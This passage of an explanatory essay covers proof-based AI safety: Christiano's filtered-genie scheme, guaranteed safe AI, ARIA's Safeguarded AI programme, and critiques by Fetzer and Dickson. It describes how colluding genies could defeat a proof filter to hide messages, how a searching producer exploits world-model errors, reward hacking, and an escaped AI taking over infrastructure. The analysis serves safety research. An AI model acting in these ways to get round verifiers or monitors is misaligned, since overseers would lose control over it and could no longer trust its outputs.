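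Chen and colleagues have a method for tasks whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the judgments change. The number of judgments the checker needs then depends mainly on that fraction rather than on the document's length. Reviewing a contract that one bad clause can ruin is not such a task.

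## The idea becomes a plan for AI: provably safe systems and guaranteed safe AI

Early writers on AI safety imagined a producer far more intelligent than its users and hostile to them. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano (2010) compared such an AI to a genie in a bottle whose messages pass through a filter. The owner can destroy the genie or release it into another world where it can do no harm, and the genie wants to be released more than it wants anything else.

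If the filter passes on every valid proof of a theorem, the genie can choose a proof that also contains a threat or a trick. Christiano's filter therefore reports only whether the genie supplied a valid proof. The owner then works out a proof from these yes-or-no reports, using a new genie for each question:

1. Can you find a proof one bit long? Two bits? The owner continues until a genie succeeds.
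2. Can you find a proof of that length that begins with 0? If not, the first bit is 1.
3. The owner settles each later bit in the same way.

The result is the shortest proof that the genies can find and, among proofs of that length, the first alphabetically. Only one proof fits this description, so the genies can't hide a message in their choice of proof. Christiano estimated that a faster version would need about 80 questions for a proof of length one trillion.

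The scheme works only if every genie supplies a proof whenever it can, because a genie can't fake a yes but can fake a no by withholding a proof. Commenters pointed out that the genies might work together to withhold short proofs, accepting the punishment, to steer the owner towards a longer proof with a message in it. Christiano then added a note that the scheme doesn't work.

Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* reaches a similar design through a dialogue. One speaker keeps adding restrictions to an AI that answers questions, and the other, a sceptic, keeps finding ways around them. In the final version, the AI can only send proofs of predetermined theorems to a checker, which outputs a single 0 or 1 before thermite destroys it. The sceptic agrees that this might be safe but calls it useless, because researchers rarely know in advance which theorem would help them. If the AI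 suggests the theorems, it regains many ways to influence people.

This objection has less force when people can state the theorem beforehand, as they can for "this program obeys this policy". Self-Aware Systems' *Design principles for safe AGI* (2011), a set of slides by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, lists such properties, for example that a program will use only specified resources and will reliably shut down in specified conditions. Omohundro warns that such proofs are only as good as the model of the hardware and its surroundings. His roadmap starts with limited systems that are provably safe on ordinary hardware, then uses them to design better hardware for their successors. He named this staged approach in *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (2013).

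These plans still needed something that could write the proofs. In 2020 the AI researcher Christian Szegedy proposed training an AI system on the literature of mathematics and computer science. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes how this could work. One model translates ordinary mathematical writing into formal statements (*autoformalization*), and another tries to prove them. The prover learns from each success. If a proved statement is as useful as the original for proving other statements, the translator learns from it too. The usefulness test is needed because a proof shows only that the formal statement is true, and a mistranslation can also be true.

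### Hardware that runs only proved code

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, turned the idea into a plan for controlling artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do every kind of intellectual work that people can. They divide the production of proof-carrying code into four tasks:

1. Discover the necessary algorithms and knowledge.
2. Write the specification.
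3. Write code that meets the specification.
4. Prove that the code meets it.

People would keep control of the second task, with AI helping them look for missing requirements. AI would do the other three, but would not write the proof checker. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledged that no AI in 2023 could write and verify code on the scale they had in mind, but hoped one soon could.

One part of the plan, which they call controversial, is that the finished programs would generally not be neural networks. They consider the inner workings of language models too messy to verify easily. Neural networks learn well because small adjustments to their numbers can gradually improve them, whereas a search through all possible programs has no such guidance. But once a network has learned a good algorithm, they argue, ordinary software could run it just as efficiently.

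A language model could write this software directly, but an AI able to turn all its own knowledge into code might already be an AGI, and by then it could be too late. Alternatively, a second AI could extract the model's algorithms by *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its outputs. Tegmark and Omohundro support this route with examples of rapid progress in understanding parts of networks, but they don't give an example of a large language model converted into verified code.

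Proofs would offer little protection if people could run unproved code elsewhere. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want a global standard for *provably compliant hardware*, chips that run a program only if it comes with a proof that it meets requirements suited to its risks. *Provable contracts* would extend this to physical actions by having secure hardware check that certain conditions hold before a machine acts.

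Their example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, pays a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. Under the plan, the design program, the chips it runs on, the DNA synthesizer and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the attackers would have to defeat all of these checks. Other contracts could make a program expire on a certain date or work only in a certain place. Chips could also be made to need a steady supply of digital tokens, and whoever issued the tokens could shut down an AI system by withholding them.

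All this depends on hardware that an attacker can't alter. A chip might detect tampering and erase its secret keys, but an attacker could trigger this defence on purpose to disable the chip. Tegmark and Omohundro list provably compliant hardware and proofs of tamper detection among the problems researchers still have to solve.

### Why a proof binds a more capable producer

Tegmark and Omohundro rely on proof because even the most intelligent system "cannot prove a mathematical falsehood". The full argument needs four premises:

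1. The required statement is true only if the program or action is safe.
2. False statements have no proofs.
3. The checker accepts only genuine proofs of the required statement.
4. No program runs, and no machine acts, without the checker's approval.

Therefore every program that runs is safe, and so is every action. None of the premises is about the producer, so the conclusion holds even if the producer is far more intelligent than its users.

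Intelligence makes no difference to the second premise, provided that the axioms are consistent. For example, 8,053 is prime, so nobody, however clever, can write it as a product of two whole numbers greater than 1. The other premises are about the specification, the checker and its enforcement. People build these, and a more capable producer is more likely to find their flaws. It might notice that a careless checker accepts "1 × 8,053", persuade an operator to bypass the checker, or find a harmful plan that the specification permits.

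Tegmark and Omohundro want to make these parts simple enough to trust. They point to a 300-line Python checker for Metamath, a language for formal proofs.

In *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs*, Carlson instead suggests probabilistic proofs for a series of AI generations that differ dramatically in computing power. This weakens the second premise, because a false statement has a small probability of passing.

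Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that systems without proofs are dangerous. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that holds in every situation the axioms allow has a proof from those axioms. Computers have a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there is some way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it. However, a proof may exist and be too long to write down, so the lack of a known proof is weak evidence of a flaw.

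### World model, specification and verifier

At the Bletchley summit on AI safety in 2023, Dalrymple, Tegmark and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell recognised how similar their plans were. In May 2024 they and 13 others, including Omohundro and Szegedy, named this family of approaches *guaranteed safe AI*. They argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence. For example, ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release.

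Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from three components:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world. It should cover all future effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, allow for more possibilities than can really occur.
- The *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. It should express society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation.
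- The *verifier* provides a guarantee, such as a proof certificate, that the AI system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

"Safety" here covers any especially important requirement, including some that Alpern and Schneider would call liveness properties. The verifier may both find the proof and check it, but only the checking corresponds to what the checker does in proof-carrying code.

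The formal definition uses a set S of world states, a set A of actions and a set O of observations. Δ(X) is the set of all probability distributions over a set X, and P(X) is the set of all subsets of X.

- A policy π describes how the AI system behaves. From everything the system has observed and done so far, it gives the probability of each possible next action.
- A world model is a function m: S × A → P(Δ(O × S)). From a state and an action, it gives a set of probability distributions over what the system observes and which state comes next.
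- A specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy and a world model.
- A verifier V calculates or estimates ψ(π, m) and returns a set of possible values.

The system qualifies if V(π, m) lies in a permitted set.

A world model can return several probability distributions because the people who build it may not know the exact probabilities. A model of a fair die needs only one distribution, but a model of a driver at a junction might give a range for the chance of braking, such as 60 to 90 per cent. Uncertainty about the probabilities themselves is called *Knightian uncertainty*. To handle human behaviour, the model can list everything a person might do, and the verifier must then confirm that the system is safe in each case.

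### A bound on the probability of harm

Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a dam, and the public will accept a flood risk of at most 1 per cent a day. The guarantee would take this form:

For every distribution that m allows, the probability of a flood within 24 hours under π is at most 0.01.

Suppose also that the verifier proves that, as long as no flood has happened, the chance of one in the next hour is never more than 0.0001. The chance over 24 hours is then at most 24 × 0.0001 = 0.0024, so the system passes.

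This bound holds only if the model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for error. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably satisfies its specification for n steps should satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step is an hour and ε is 0.001, that lower bound is about 97.6 per cent for a day. The remaining 2.4 per cent is ten times the flood risk calculated within the model. For 1,000 hours, the lower bound falls to about 37 per cent. The value of ε has to come from evidence about the world, because the proof doesn't supply it.

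A short deployment therefore allows a stronger guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest running a system for a limited period, then switching to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. They would also monitor the system's surroundings for signs that the model is wrong, and keep a simpler backup controller. The backup is necessary because stopping isn't always safe. A host that rejects a packet filter loses only a convenience, but a car on a motorway still needs a controller if the main one loses its approval.

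### The graded options

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if someone could build them. Each column has its own scale, so level 4 in one doesn't correspond to level 4 in another:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data and the system's design | None | No quantitative guarantee |
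| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models made by people | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI that nobody can inspect | Standard tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Handwritten formal rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
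| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logical formulas in which neural networks define some concepts | Automated search for failures, guided by the system's responses |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Formal parts written by AI and audited by people | The same search, also guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | – | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive safety | A method that would eventually cover every input if it ran forever |
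| 7 | – | Everything that people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a known limit on how much remains unchecked after a finite time |
| 9 | – | – | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" says that a strong guarantee from the verifier requires level 8, 9 or 10. At level 9, people can read a small checker instead of a long formal proof, as under the de Bruijn criterion. Level 8 does not meet that criterion if the search produces no separate certificate, because users must then trust the search program.

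The highest level isn't always necessary or possible. Proving that a program always sorts a list doesn't require a world model. A robot's designers could combine a very strong model of its sensors with a weaker one of the people around it. Tegmark and Omohundro called their approach the only path to controllable AGI, but the 2024 framework, which they also signed, recommends a range of methods, including testing.

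### From machine code to the outside world

Each part of proof-carrying code has a counterpart in the new framework:

| Proof-carrying code | Guaranteed safe AI |
|---|---|
| The untrusted program | The AI system's policy or one of its outputs |
| The description of the processor | The world model |
| The safety policy's rules about memory | The safety specification |
| The precondition | Assumptions about the state of the world at the start |
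| The proof of the verification condition | The certificate that the specification holds relative to the world model |
| The host's proof checker | The checking part of the verifier |

The specifications can be much broader than Necula and Lee's policy, which required that a forbidden memory access never happen. A specification can limit the probability of an event, and it can include hyperproperties, such as secrecy policies that compare two runs.

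The larger change is where the description of the world comes from. Necula and Lee described a processor that engineers had designed to follow a manual. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is close to this: an AI system that translates programs from C to Rust. Its world model only has to specify limits on the programs' inputs and on what an attacker can do. Another example, an AI system for medical diagnosis, needs a model of the human body.

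People may not be able to write such a model by hand, so one suggestion is that language models write it as a program that experts can inspect. In 1996, the people who controlled the host set its safety policy, but here an AI system might help write the premises of its own safety proof. The guarantee then depends on people noticing any mistakes or omissions in those premises.

### Proofs about networks and checks on outputs

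A proof about a neural network has to cover every input the network might receive. Suppose a network controls a heater, and someone proves that each minute it at least halves any temperature error of up to 3 degrees, while draughts add at most 1 degree. An error of at most 3 degrees is then at most 2.5 degrees a minute later, so it never exceeds 3 degrees if it starts within that limit. "The error is at most 3 degrees" works like a loop invariant, because one calculation covers every later minute.

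Finding such a certificate for a complicated system can be hard. In *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann suggests training an AI to find a *neural certificate*, a learned mathematical function whose existence implies the desired property. Someone still has to check that the function meets its conditions in every relevant state, but Ammann expects checking the function to be far easier than finding it.

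For some networks, people can't write down what correct behaviour would be. For example, it is hard to write a formula for "recognises pedestrians correctly", but easier to write one for "the car doesn't hit anything". In 2022 the computer scientist Sanjit Seshia and colleagues therefore recommended specifying the safety of the whole system. They proposed replacing complicated networks with simpler mathematical descriptions in the proof, and dividing the proof among the system's parts.

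The alternative is to check each output, such as a proposed schedule for a power grid. This doesn't require anyone to understand the neural network, but a proof that one schedule is safe doesn't cover the next, so each schedule needs its own proof.

When a network's output is itself a program, one proof can cover every run of the program, even if nobody understands the network that wrote it. Tegmark and Omohundro rely on this when they use networks to write conventional software.

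| Proposal | What the proofs are about | Does it need proofs about neural networks? |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and Yudkowsky | Theorems that people have chosen | No |
| Szegedy | Formal statements translated from ordinary writing | No |
| Tegmark and Omohundro | Programs written by AI, and actions that AI recommends | Generally not |
| Seshia and colleagues | Whole systems that contain networks | Yes, often using simplified descriptions of the networks |
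| Dalrymple and colleagues | AI systems or their outputs | Only if the proof is about the AI system itself |
| Ammann | Software, hardware and control systems | For neural controllers |

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest project described here is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. Dalrymple, who proposed combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs in *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023), became the programme's first director. The programme has run since mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027.

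According to Ammann, who has since become director, the original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. The programme had three parts:

- *Scaffolding* would create a language and platform for writing world models and specifications and for checking certificates.
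- *Machine learning* would develop AI systems that could use the platform. Because of the possible risks, ARIA (2025) wanted the organisation hosting this work to set new standards of governance and security.
- *Applications* would try out the approach on real problems, such as balancing an energy grid.

Much of the early funding went to theory. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists work at Tallinn University of Technology on languages for specifications and models, and at the University of Kent on analysing programs that use probabilities. ARIA (2025) offered another £14.2 million for three to six teams to build the platform's software and the tools for using it. Six more teams study how specifications can reflect a society's values. In one application project, researchers interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes.

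ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the plan in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI companies' models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million intended for the machine-learning work to the platform, now called *Tooling*.

ARIA later dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical systems, and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* attributes the change to rapid progress, which had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper can control only the AI systems that have to go through it, and anyone can run an openly available model without one. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme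 now puts more emphasis on making society resilient to AI than on controlling how people deploy it.

The revised plan of May 2026 has two parts, Tooling and Applications. The tools are meant for large groups of AI agents working on proofs in parallel. A shared database could reject any new fact that came without a valid proof, while a small trusted checker examined the certificates. Ammann expects people will mainly have to trust the specifications and the assumptions behind them. The programme is therefore also developing tools that look for unusual cases and hidden assumptions, so a few people can review the work of many agents.

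By early December 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The projects range from systems for containing AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. More teams can apply through a rolling call to work in eight-week sprints. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* says that a separate partner will attack each verified system to look for weaknesses. Ammann hopes to move on to more complicated physical systems as the tools improve. For now, the programme has returned to the kind of problem for which Necula and Lee designed proof-carrying code, though it aims to prove stronger properties of much larger systems.

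Dalrymple also hopes that AI companies will use the tools to train their models. A proof has to cover every case, so it would be harder for a model to earn rewards without doing the task properly than it is with ordinary tests.

Ammann's plan assumes that AI agents can greatly speed up this work even if nobody trusts them blindly. Their contribution still depends on how reliable they are and how well their aims match their users', which Ammann lists as an open question.

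## Can the outside world be put into a proof?

The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is older than the proposals for it. In *Program Verification*, Fetzer (1988) argued that nobody can prove how even an ordinary program will behave on a real computer. A proof about rivers, laboratories or people would face the same difficulty on a much larger scale.

### Fetzer's objection

Fetzer, a philosopher, thought that supporters of program verification used the word "program" in two senses. One is an algorithm, a logical structure that people can prove theorems about. The other is a running program, which is part of a chain of physical causes. People can learn what it does only by observation, which never gives certainty. He concluded that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

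Some computer scientists had invited this. Barwise's 1989 review of the dispute, *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, quotes C. A. R. Hoare's claim that pure deduction from a program's text can in principle reveal all the consequences of running it. Taken literally, that can't be right, because those consequences also depend on things the text doesn't describe, such as the power supply.

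Bevier, Smith and Young replied that a proof can describe the machine down to its logic gates. A physical AND gate does not always behave like the mathematical function AND, but they considered the difference too small to matter. They argued that denying any relation between the two would mean denying that mathematics can usefully describe anything physical, which would rule out physics as well. They wanted accurate predictions rather than certainty. Dobson and Randell thought that supporters had oversold verification, and that Fetzer had confused the reasons a program works with the reasons for believing that it will. In their view, a proof shows only that certain kinds of error are impossible.

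Barwise answers that people can learn something about the world from a theorem about a model only if the model fits the world, and that usually nobody can prove that it does. Barwise calls forgetting this the Fallacy of Identification. But people can have good evidence that a model fits, and the evidence is better for models of computers than for most others, because people built computers and understand how they work.

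In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) thinks that Fetzer's argument refutes only the claim that verification makes testing unnecessary. Paulson asked Gerwin Klein how the developers of seL4, the verified operating system kernel, test it. They test the code that the proof assumes is correct, the configurations it doesn't cover, the kernel's speed, and whether the kernel's interface is what they intended. The evidence Paulson knows of suggests that bugs in such systems turn up in the unverified parts, not in the verified code.

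For software, then, Fetzer was right that a proof cannot make us certain how a program will behave on a real machine, but wrong to infer that proofs are of little use. Barwise adds that when a trusted model turns out to be wrong, people revise it and hope the consequences were not serious. That policy is reasonable for a packet filter but much less comforting for an AI system whose first serious mistake could be a catastrophe.

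### Mars landers, viruses and misinformation

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) raises similar doubts about the plans of Tegmark and Omohundro and of Dalrymple and colleagues. Nobody has proved that a drone cannot crash or that a DNA synthesizer cannot make smallpox. Such proofs would be worth a lot of money, so Dickson takes their absence as a sign that they are not practical.

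Dickson's best example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool called PropCheck to show that the landing software would not fail because of its own flaws. They proved nothing about the landing itself, or about what would happen if a transistor was defective. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis puts software at roughly 20 per cent of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50 per cent to about 40.

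Several things are missing, according to Dickson, before a proof could cover the other 80 per cent of such risks, or the larger risks from AI:

- *Rules.* Predicting precisely what a new virus does to people would require simulating a human body for years. One of the most advanced simulations of 2022 covered a single cell, chosen for its simplicity, for 20 minutes of simulated time. A human body has about 36 trillion cells.
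- *Data.* A simulation also needs a starting state. Scientists at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the result filled 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would fill 1.4 million petabytes.
- *Definitions.* A genuine photograph can mislead people who see it out of context. A chatbot's developers also can't know whether an answer will end up in a private email or a political speech, so they don't know whose minds to model.
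- *Identity.* The owner of a DNA synthesizer has to know that it matches the machine described in the proof, down to the wiring. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect it at all.

Proof-carrying code avoids the last problem because the host computes the formula from the same code it is about to run. For physical machines, Dickson expects any proof to need intensive and continuous inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept. The tamper-detecting hardware that Tegmark and Omohundro want would reduce the need for inspections, if someone can build it.

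In the essay's comments on the forum LessWrong, Omohundro replied that physicists already have the missing rules, because known physics covers everything in ordinary experience. It holds up to energies of about 10¹¹ electronvolts, whereas breaking a chemical bond takes less than 10. Another commenter objected that knowing the laws is different from being able to calculate with them. Nobody could predict from the laws alone how water freezes under pressure, so scientists and engineers fill the gaps with measurements and generous safety margins. A third commenter defended Omohundro on the physics, but noted that supercomputers can calculate nuclei of only about two particles from the basic theory, while an oxygen nucleus has 16. Neither of the other commenters had much hope for formal verification that starts from fundamental physics. Their doubts count against the level 4 world models in the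 guaranteed safe AI framework, because people would have to prove that those models are sound simplifications of physical laws.

Omohundro's more persuasive reply is that engineers can choose what to build. No program can decide, for every possible program, whether it is safe, but programmers can write programs whose safety is easy to prove, and Omohundro wants the same approach for physical systems. The history of bridges gives this some support. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. Dickson would fairly call that figure an estimate and not a guarantee, but an improvement of that size is still worth having.

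One commenter on Dickson's essay called parts of it a straw man. A synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens needs a list of forbidden sequences and a way to compare sequences, not a simulated body. Dickson also says the advocates mostly hope for failure rates of zero, yet Tegmark and Omohundro ask for proofs that bad outcomes "have probabilities below specified limits". However, a list of forbidden sequences protects people only from the sequences on it. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest limiting the harmfulness of molecules found by automated medical research, which does require the biology that Dickson thinks is out of reach. They acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells. They would infer those facts from observations and allow for uncertainty. Dickson replies that collecting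 such data is often the hardest and most expensive part of modelling.

Dickson also predicted that AI would be a major help against serious AI threats only once it was superintelligent, if at all. For software, this already looks too pessimistic. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. But Dickson had expected AI to get better at proving. Dickson's doubts were about modelling and measurement, and a better theorem prover doesn't by itself produce data about human cells.

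Dalrymple and colleagues have two more general replies to the charge that the world is too complex. One is that an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This argument has two weaknesses. The AI system's knowledge may be in a form that people can't read, and a system that predicts badly can still do a lot of damage by accident.

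Their other reply is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps because people can criticise an assumption only if they know about it. A test on the actual machine, however, can reveal effects that nobody thought to write down. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) accepts both formal proofs and tests among several kinds of evidence, and judges a proof partly by how closely the verified model matches the system as built.

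### One in a million and one in a hundred

Suppose that an AI system runs a water treatment plant. A proof shows that, if the world model is adequate, the probability of poisoning the water in a year is at most 10⁻⁶, or one in a million. Engineers think that the probability that the model is inadequate is 10⁻², or one in a hundred. If it is inadequate, the proof says nothing about the risk, so the only safe assumption is that the harm happens. The overall probability of harm is then at most

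0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻² × 1 ≈ 0.010001.

The bound is almost exactly one in a hundred. Nearly all of it comes from doubt about the model, so a proof a thousand times stronger would hardly change it.

The bound is pessimistic, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. If harm followed in only one such case in a hundred, the total would be about one in 10,000. But the one-in-a-hundred figure would also need evidence about situations that the model gets wrong.

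A narrower task can improve both numbers. Suppose that the AI system only sets the speed of the chlorine pump, and a mechanical valve limits the flow. Fewer things can go wrong within the model, and the model has to describe only a pump, a valve and a tank, which engineers can test thoroughly. The figures might then look like this:

| Task | Harm if the model is adequate | Chance that the model is inadequate | Overall bound |
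|---|---|---|---|
| Run the plant | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻² | 1.0001% |
| Run the plant, with a stronger proof | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻² | 1.0000% |
| Set the pump speed | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ | 0.01001% |

The overall bound for the pump is about a hundred times lower, almost entirely because the model is more trustworthy. But someone still has to run the rest of the plant. If engineers divided the whole job into a hundred tasks like this one, each with its own proof, the hundred bounds would add up to about 1 per cent again. Narrowing the task reduces the total risk only if someone or something else can do the remaining work more safely, or if nobody needs to do it.

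Tests can support only modest claims about a model's adequacy. To be 95 per cent confident that a model fails less than once in 10,000 trials, engineers need about 30,000 trials in a row without a failure, and the trials must resemble later cases. Dalrymple and colleagues give an example of how later cases may differ. Drivers who get used to autonomous cars may begin to drive more aggressively around them, so a traffic model that was accurate when the cars arrived can become wrong.

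Monitoring with a safe fallback helps with this. If a monitor at the water plant detects 90 per cent of the model's failures early enough for a simple backup controller to prevent harm, the overall bound falls from about 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, also favours continuous monitoring and updating for the security of AI systems, and supports this with a proof that extends Gödel's reasoning to AI. But a monitor is useful only if there is a warning sign before the harm and engineers can still act on it, for example by closing a valve. They can't recall a released virus or a stolen key.

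Redundancy is another standard remedy. If two parts each fail once in n uses, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in n² uses. A plan could similarly be required to pass under two world models. If each model were wrong 1 per cent of the time, independently of the other, both would be wrong together only once in 10,000 times. But independence is hard to arrange, because two teams of modellers with the same training may well leave out the same thing.

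### When the producer searches

A producer chooses its output, often from a very large number of possibilities, and how it chooses can make an error in the model far more likely to matter. The arithmetic so far leaves this out because it treats the model's errors as chance events.

Suppose that a world model is wrong about one plan in 10,000, and that its mistake makes each of these plans look safe and unusually good. Someone who picks a plan at random has a 0.01 per cent chance of picking a bad one. A producer that examines N random plans and submits the best-looking one will submit a bad one whenever it comes across any, which has probability 1 − 0.9999ᴺ:

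| Plans examined | Chance that the submitted plan is one the model is wrong about |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | More than 99.99% |

A producer can exploit errors in the model without being malicious or knowing about them. It only has to prefer plans that do well in the model, because the plans that do best are disproportionately those whose results the model overestimates. A hostile producer that understands the world better than the modellers could find such a plan without a long search.

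This changes the meaning of the 10⁻² in the earlier calculation. Testing the model on typical plans measures how often it is wrong about those plans, but the bound depends on the probability that it is wrong about the plan the producer submits, which could be close to 1 for a capable producer. Using two models also helps less here, because a producer that must satisfy both will tend to find plans that both overrate.

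Dalrymple and colleagues try to reduce this pressure by requiring specifications that can be satisfied completely. An AI system told to make the water as safe as possible can always look for a plan with a slightly better score. If it only has to keep the risk below a fixed limit, it gains nothing by reducing the risk further. That removes one reason to keep searching, but the producer usually has another aim, such as low cost or high speed. The cheapest plan that meets a safety limit is often right at the limit, where a small error in the model is enough to make the plan unsafe.

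### How wide to make the model

The most serious answer to this problem is to use a conservative model, which allows for more than the world can really do. If the model includes everything that could happen under a plan, and the plan is safe in every possibility the model includes, then the plan is safe in reality. This holds however many plans the producer examined and whatever its goals. It also holds for plans that nobody foresaw, an advantage that *Subversion Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* claims for formal verification in general.

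A warehouse robot might need between 1 and 2 metres to stop on a dry floor. Its engineers use a model that allows any stopping distance up to 3 metres, so they don't have to predict the exact one. The specification requires the robot to be able to stop before it reaches a person. On dry floors, any route that meets the specification under this model is safe, even a strange one that a computer found after examining a billion alternatives.

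The warehouse also has a washing bay with a wet floor, where the robot needs 5 metres to stop. The engineers forgot about it, so the bay appears in the model as ordinary floor, usually empty. A producer looking for the fastest route is likely to send the robot through it. The proof is still valid, but the model no longer includes everything that could happen, and the search for a fast route leads the robot to the place where the model is wrong.

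The engineers could allow for 5 metres everywhere. The proof would cover the washing bay, but the robot would have to slow down or stop whenever anyone was nearby, and in a busy warehouse it might hardly move. Or they could add wet floors to the model, so that the longer distance applies only there. This keeps the robot useful, but somebody first has to think of water, and then of oil, ice and any other hazard. A conservative model therefore works well when people know they are unsure of a number, but it helps much less with a cause nobody has thought of, unless it is so cautious that it forbids almost everything.

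Learning the model from data has a similar problem. Dalrymple and colleagues note that many machine-learning methods make confident but wrong predictions in unfamiliar situations. They suggest keeping a range of theories, each weighted by how well it fits the evidence. A checker could then require a plan to be safe under every theory that is still plausible. Calculating the weights exactly usually takes too much computation, though approximations are improving. The method protects people only if at least one remaining theory allows for what actually happens.

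In some domains, even a well-informed modeller can't find a good compromise between caution and usefulness. A commenter on Dickson's essay imagines proving that no series of ordinary requests from a program will ever trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. Under a cautious model, any request might trigger a bug, so the program could send nothing. A less cautious model would have to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, which requires knowing about bugs that nobody has found. Software behaviour is at least exact and repeatable, and the commenter expects the corresponding problem for DNA to be much harder.

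### From chips to persuasion

The same commenter thinks that proving a program is safe from attack should not be very difficult compared with proving that it is no threat to anything else, because a defender can use an extremely conservative model. A proof about a program that receives messages can allow for every possible message, since each is only a string of bits, and the defender doesn't need to know who sent it or why. This works much less well for proving that the program won't harm the rest of the world.

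| Domain | What the model has to describe | Main weakness of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled code | A processor's instructions and any possible input | Hardware faults and timing |
| Cryptography | What an attacker can compute and observe | Designers usually assume that the underlying encryption is unbreakable |
| Bridges and aircraft controllers | Forces, materials and a limited range of conditions | Conditions outside that range |
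| Cars in traffic | Roads, weather and other drivers | People change how they drive |
| DNA synthesis | For a list of known pathogens, only sequences. For anything new, human biology | Dangerous sequences that are not on the list |
| Persuasion | What a message does to anyone who might read it | Nobody has an agreed definition of the harm |

Some advocates have concentrated on the top of this table. Omohundro wants to protect infrastructure by modelling it formally and designing it so that "adversaries in a specified class" provably cannot break it. The proof would not cover an adversary outside that class, such as one with a new kind of sensor. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* argues that the prospect of superintelligent AI could justify making a power grid more secure than would otherwise be worth the cost, because a more secure grid might make it harder for an AI model that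 had escaped its developers' control to take over.

This is a smaller aim than proving that an AI system is safe, and it should be judged as such. It limits the damage that a hostile system can do through protected machines. One of Omohundro's critics on LessWrong pointed out that such a system could instead build its own infrastructure in secret. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem, and hoped that networks of provably private sensors might one day help detect such infrastructure.

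Keeping an AI system to a narrow job is also harder than giving it one. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, warns that someone will ask a narrow tool which action would be best, have it write the answer as commands for a robot, and run the whole process in a loop. The proof may still be valid for the narrow job, but the system is now doing a broader one. The same source describes verification as an important part of a larger set of safety methods, and objects mainly to exaggerated claims about it.

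At the bottom of the table, a more accurate world model would not be enough, because the specification would also be hard to write. A cautious model of a reader would list everything the reader might do after seeing a message, and for almost any message the list would include something harmful. A precise model would have to predict individual people. Even with perfect predictions, the specification couldn't simply forbid a chatbot from changing people's minds, because a good teacher does that too. It would need a formula that separates teaching from manipulation and that a checker could apply to every conversation.

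## AI systems write proofs about real software, 2025 and 2026

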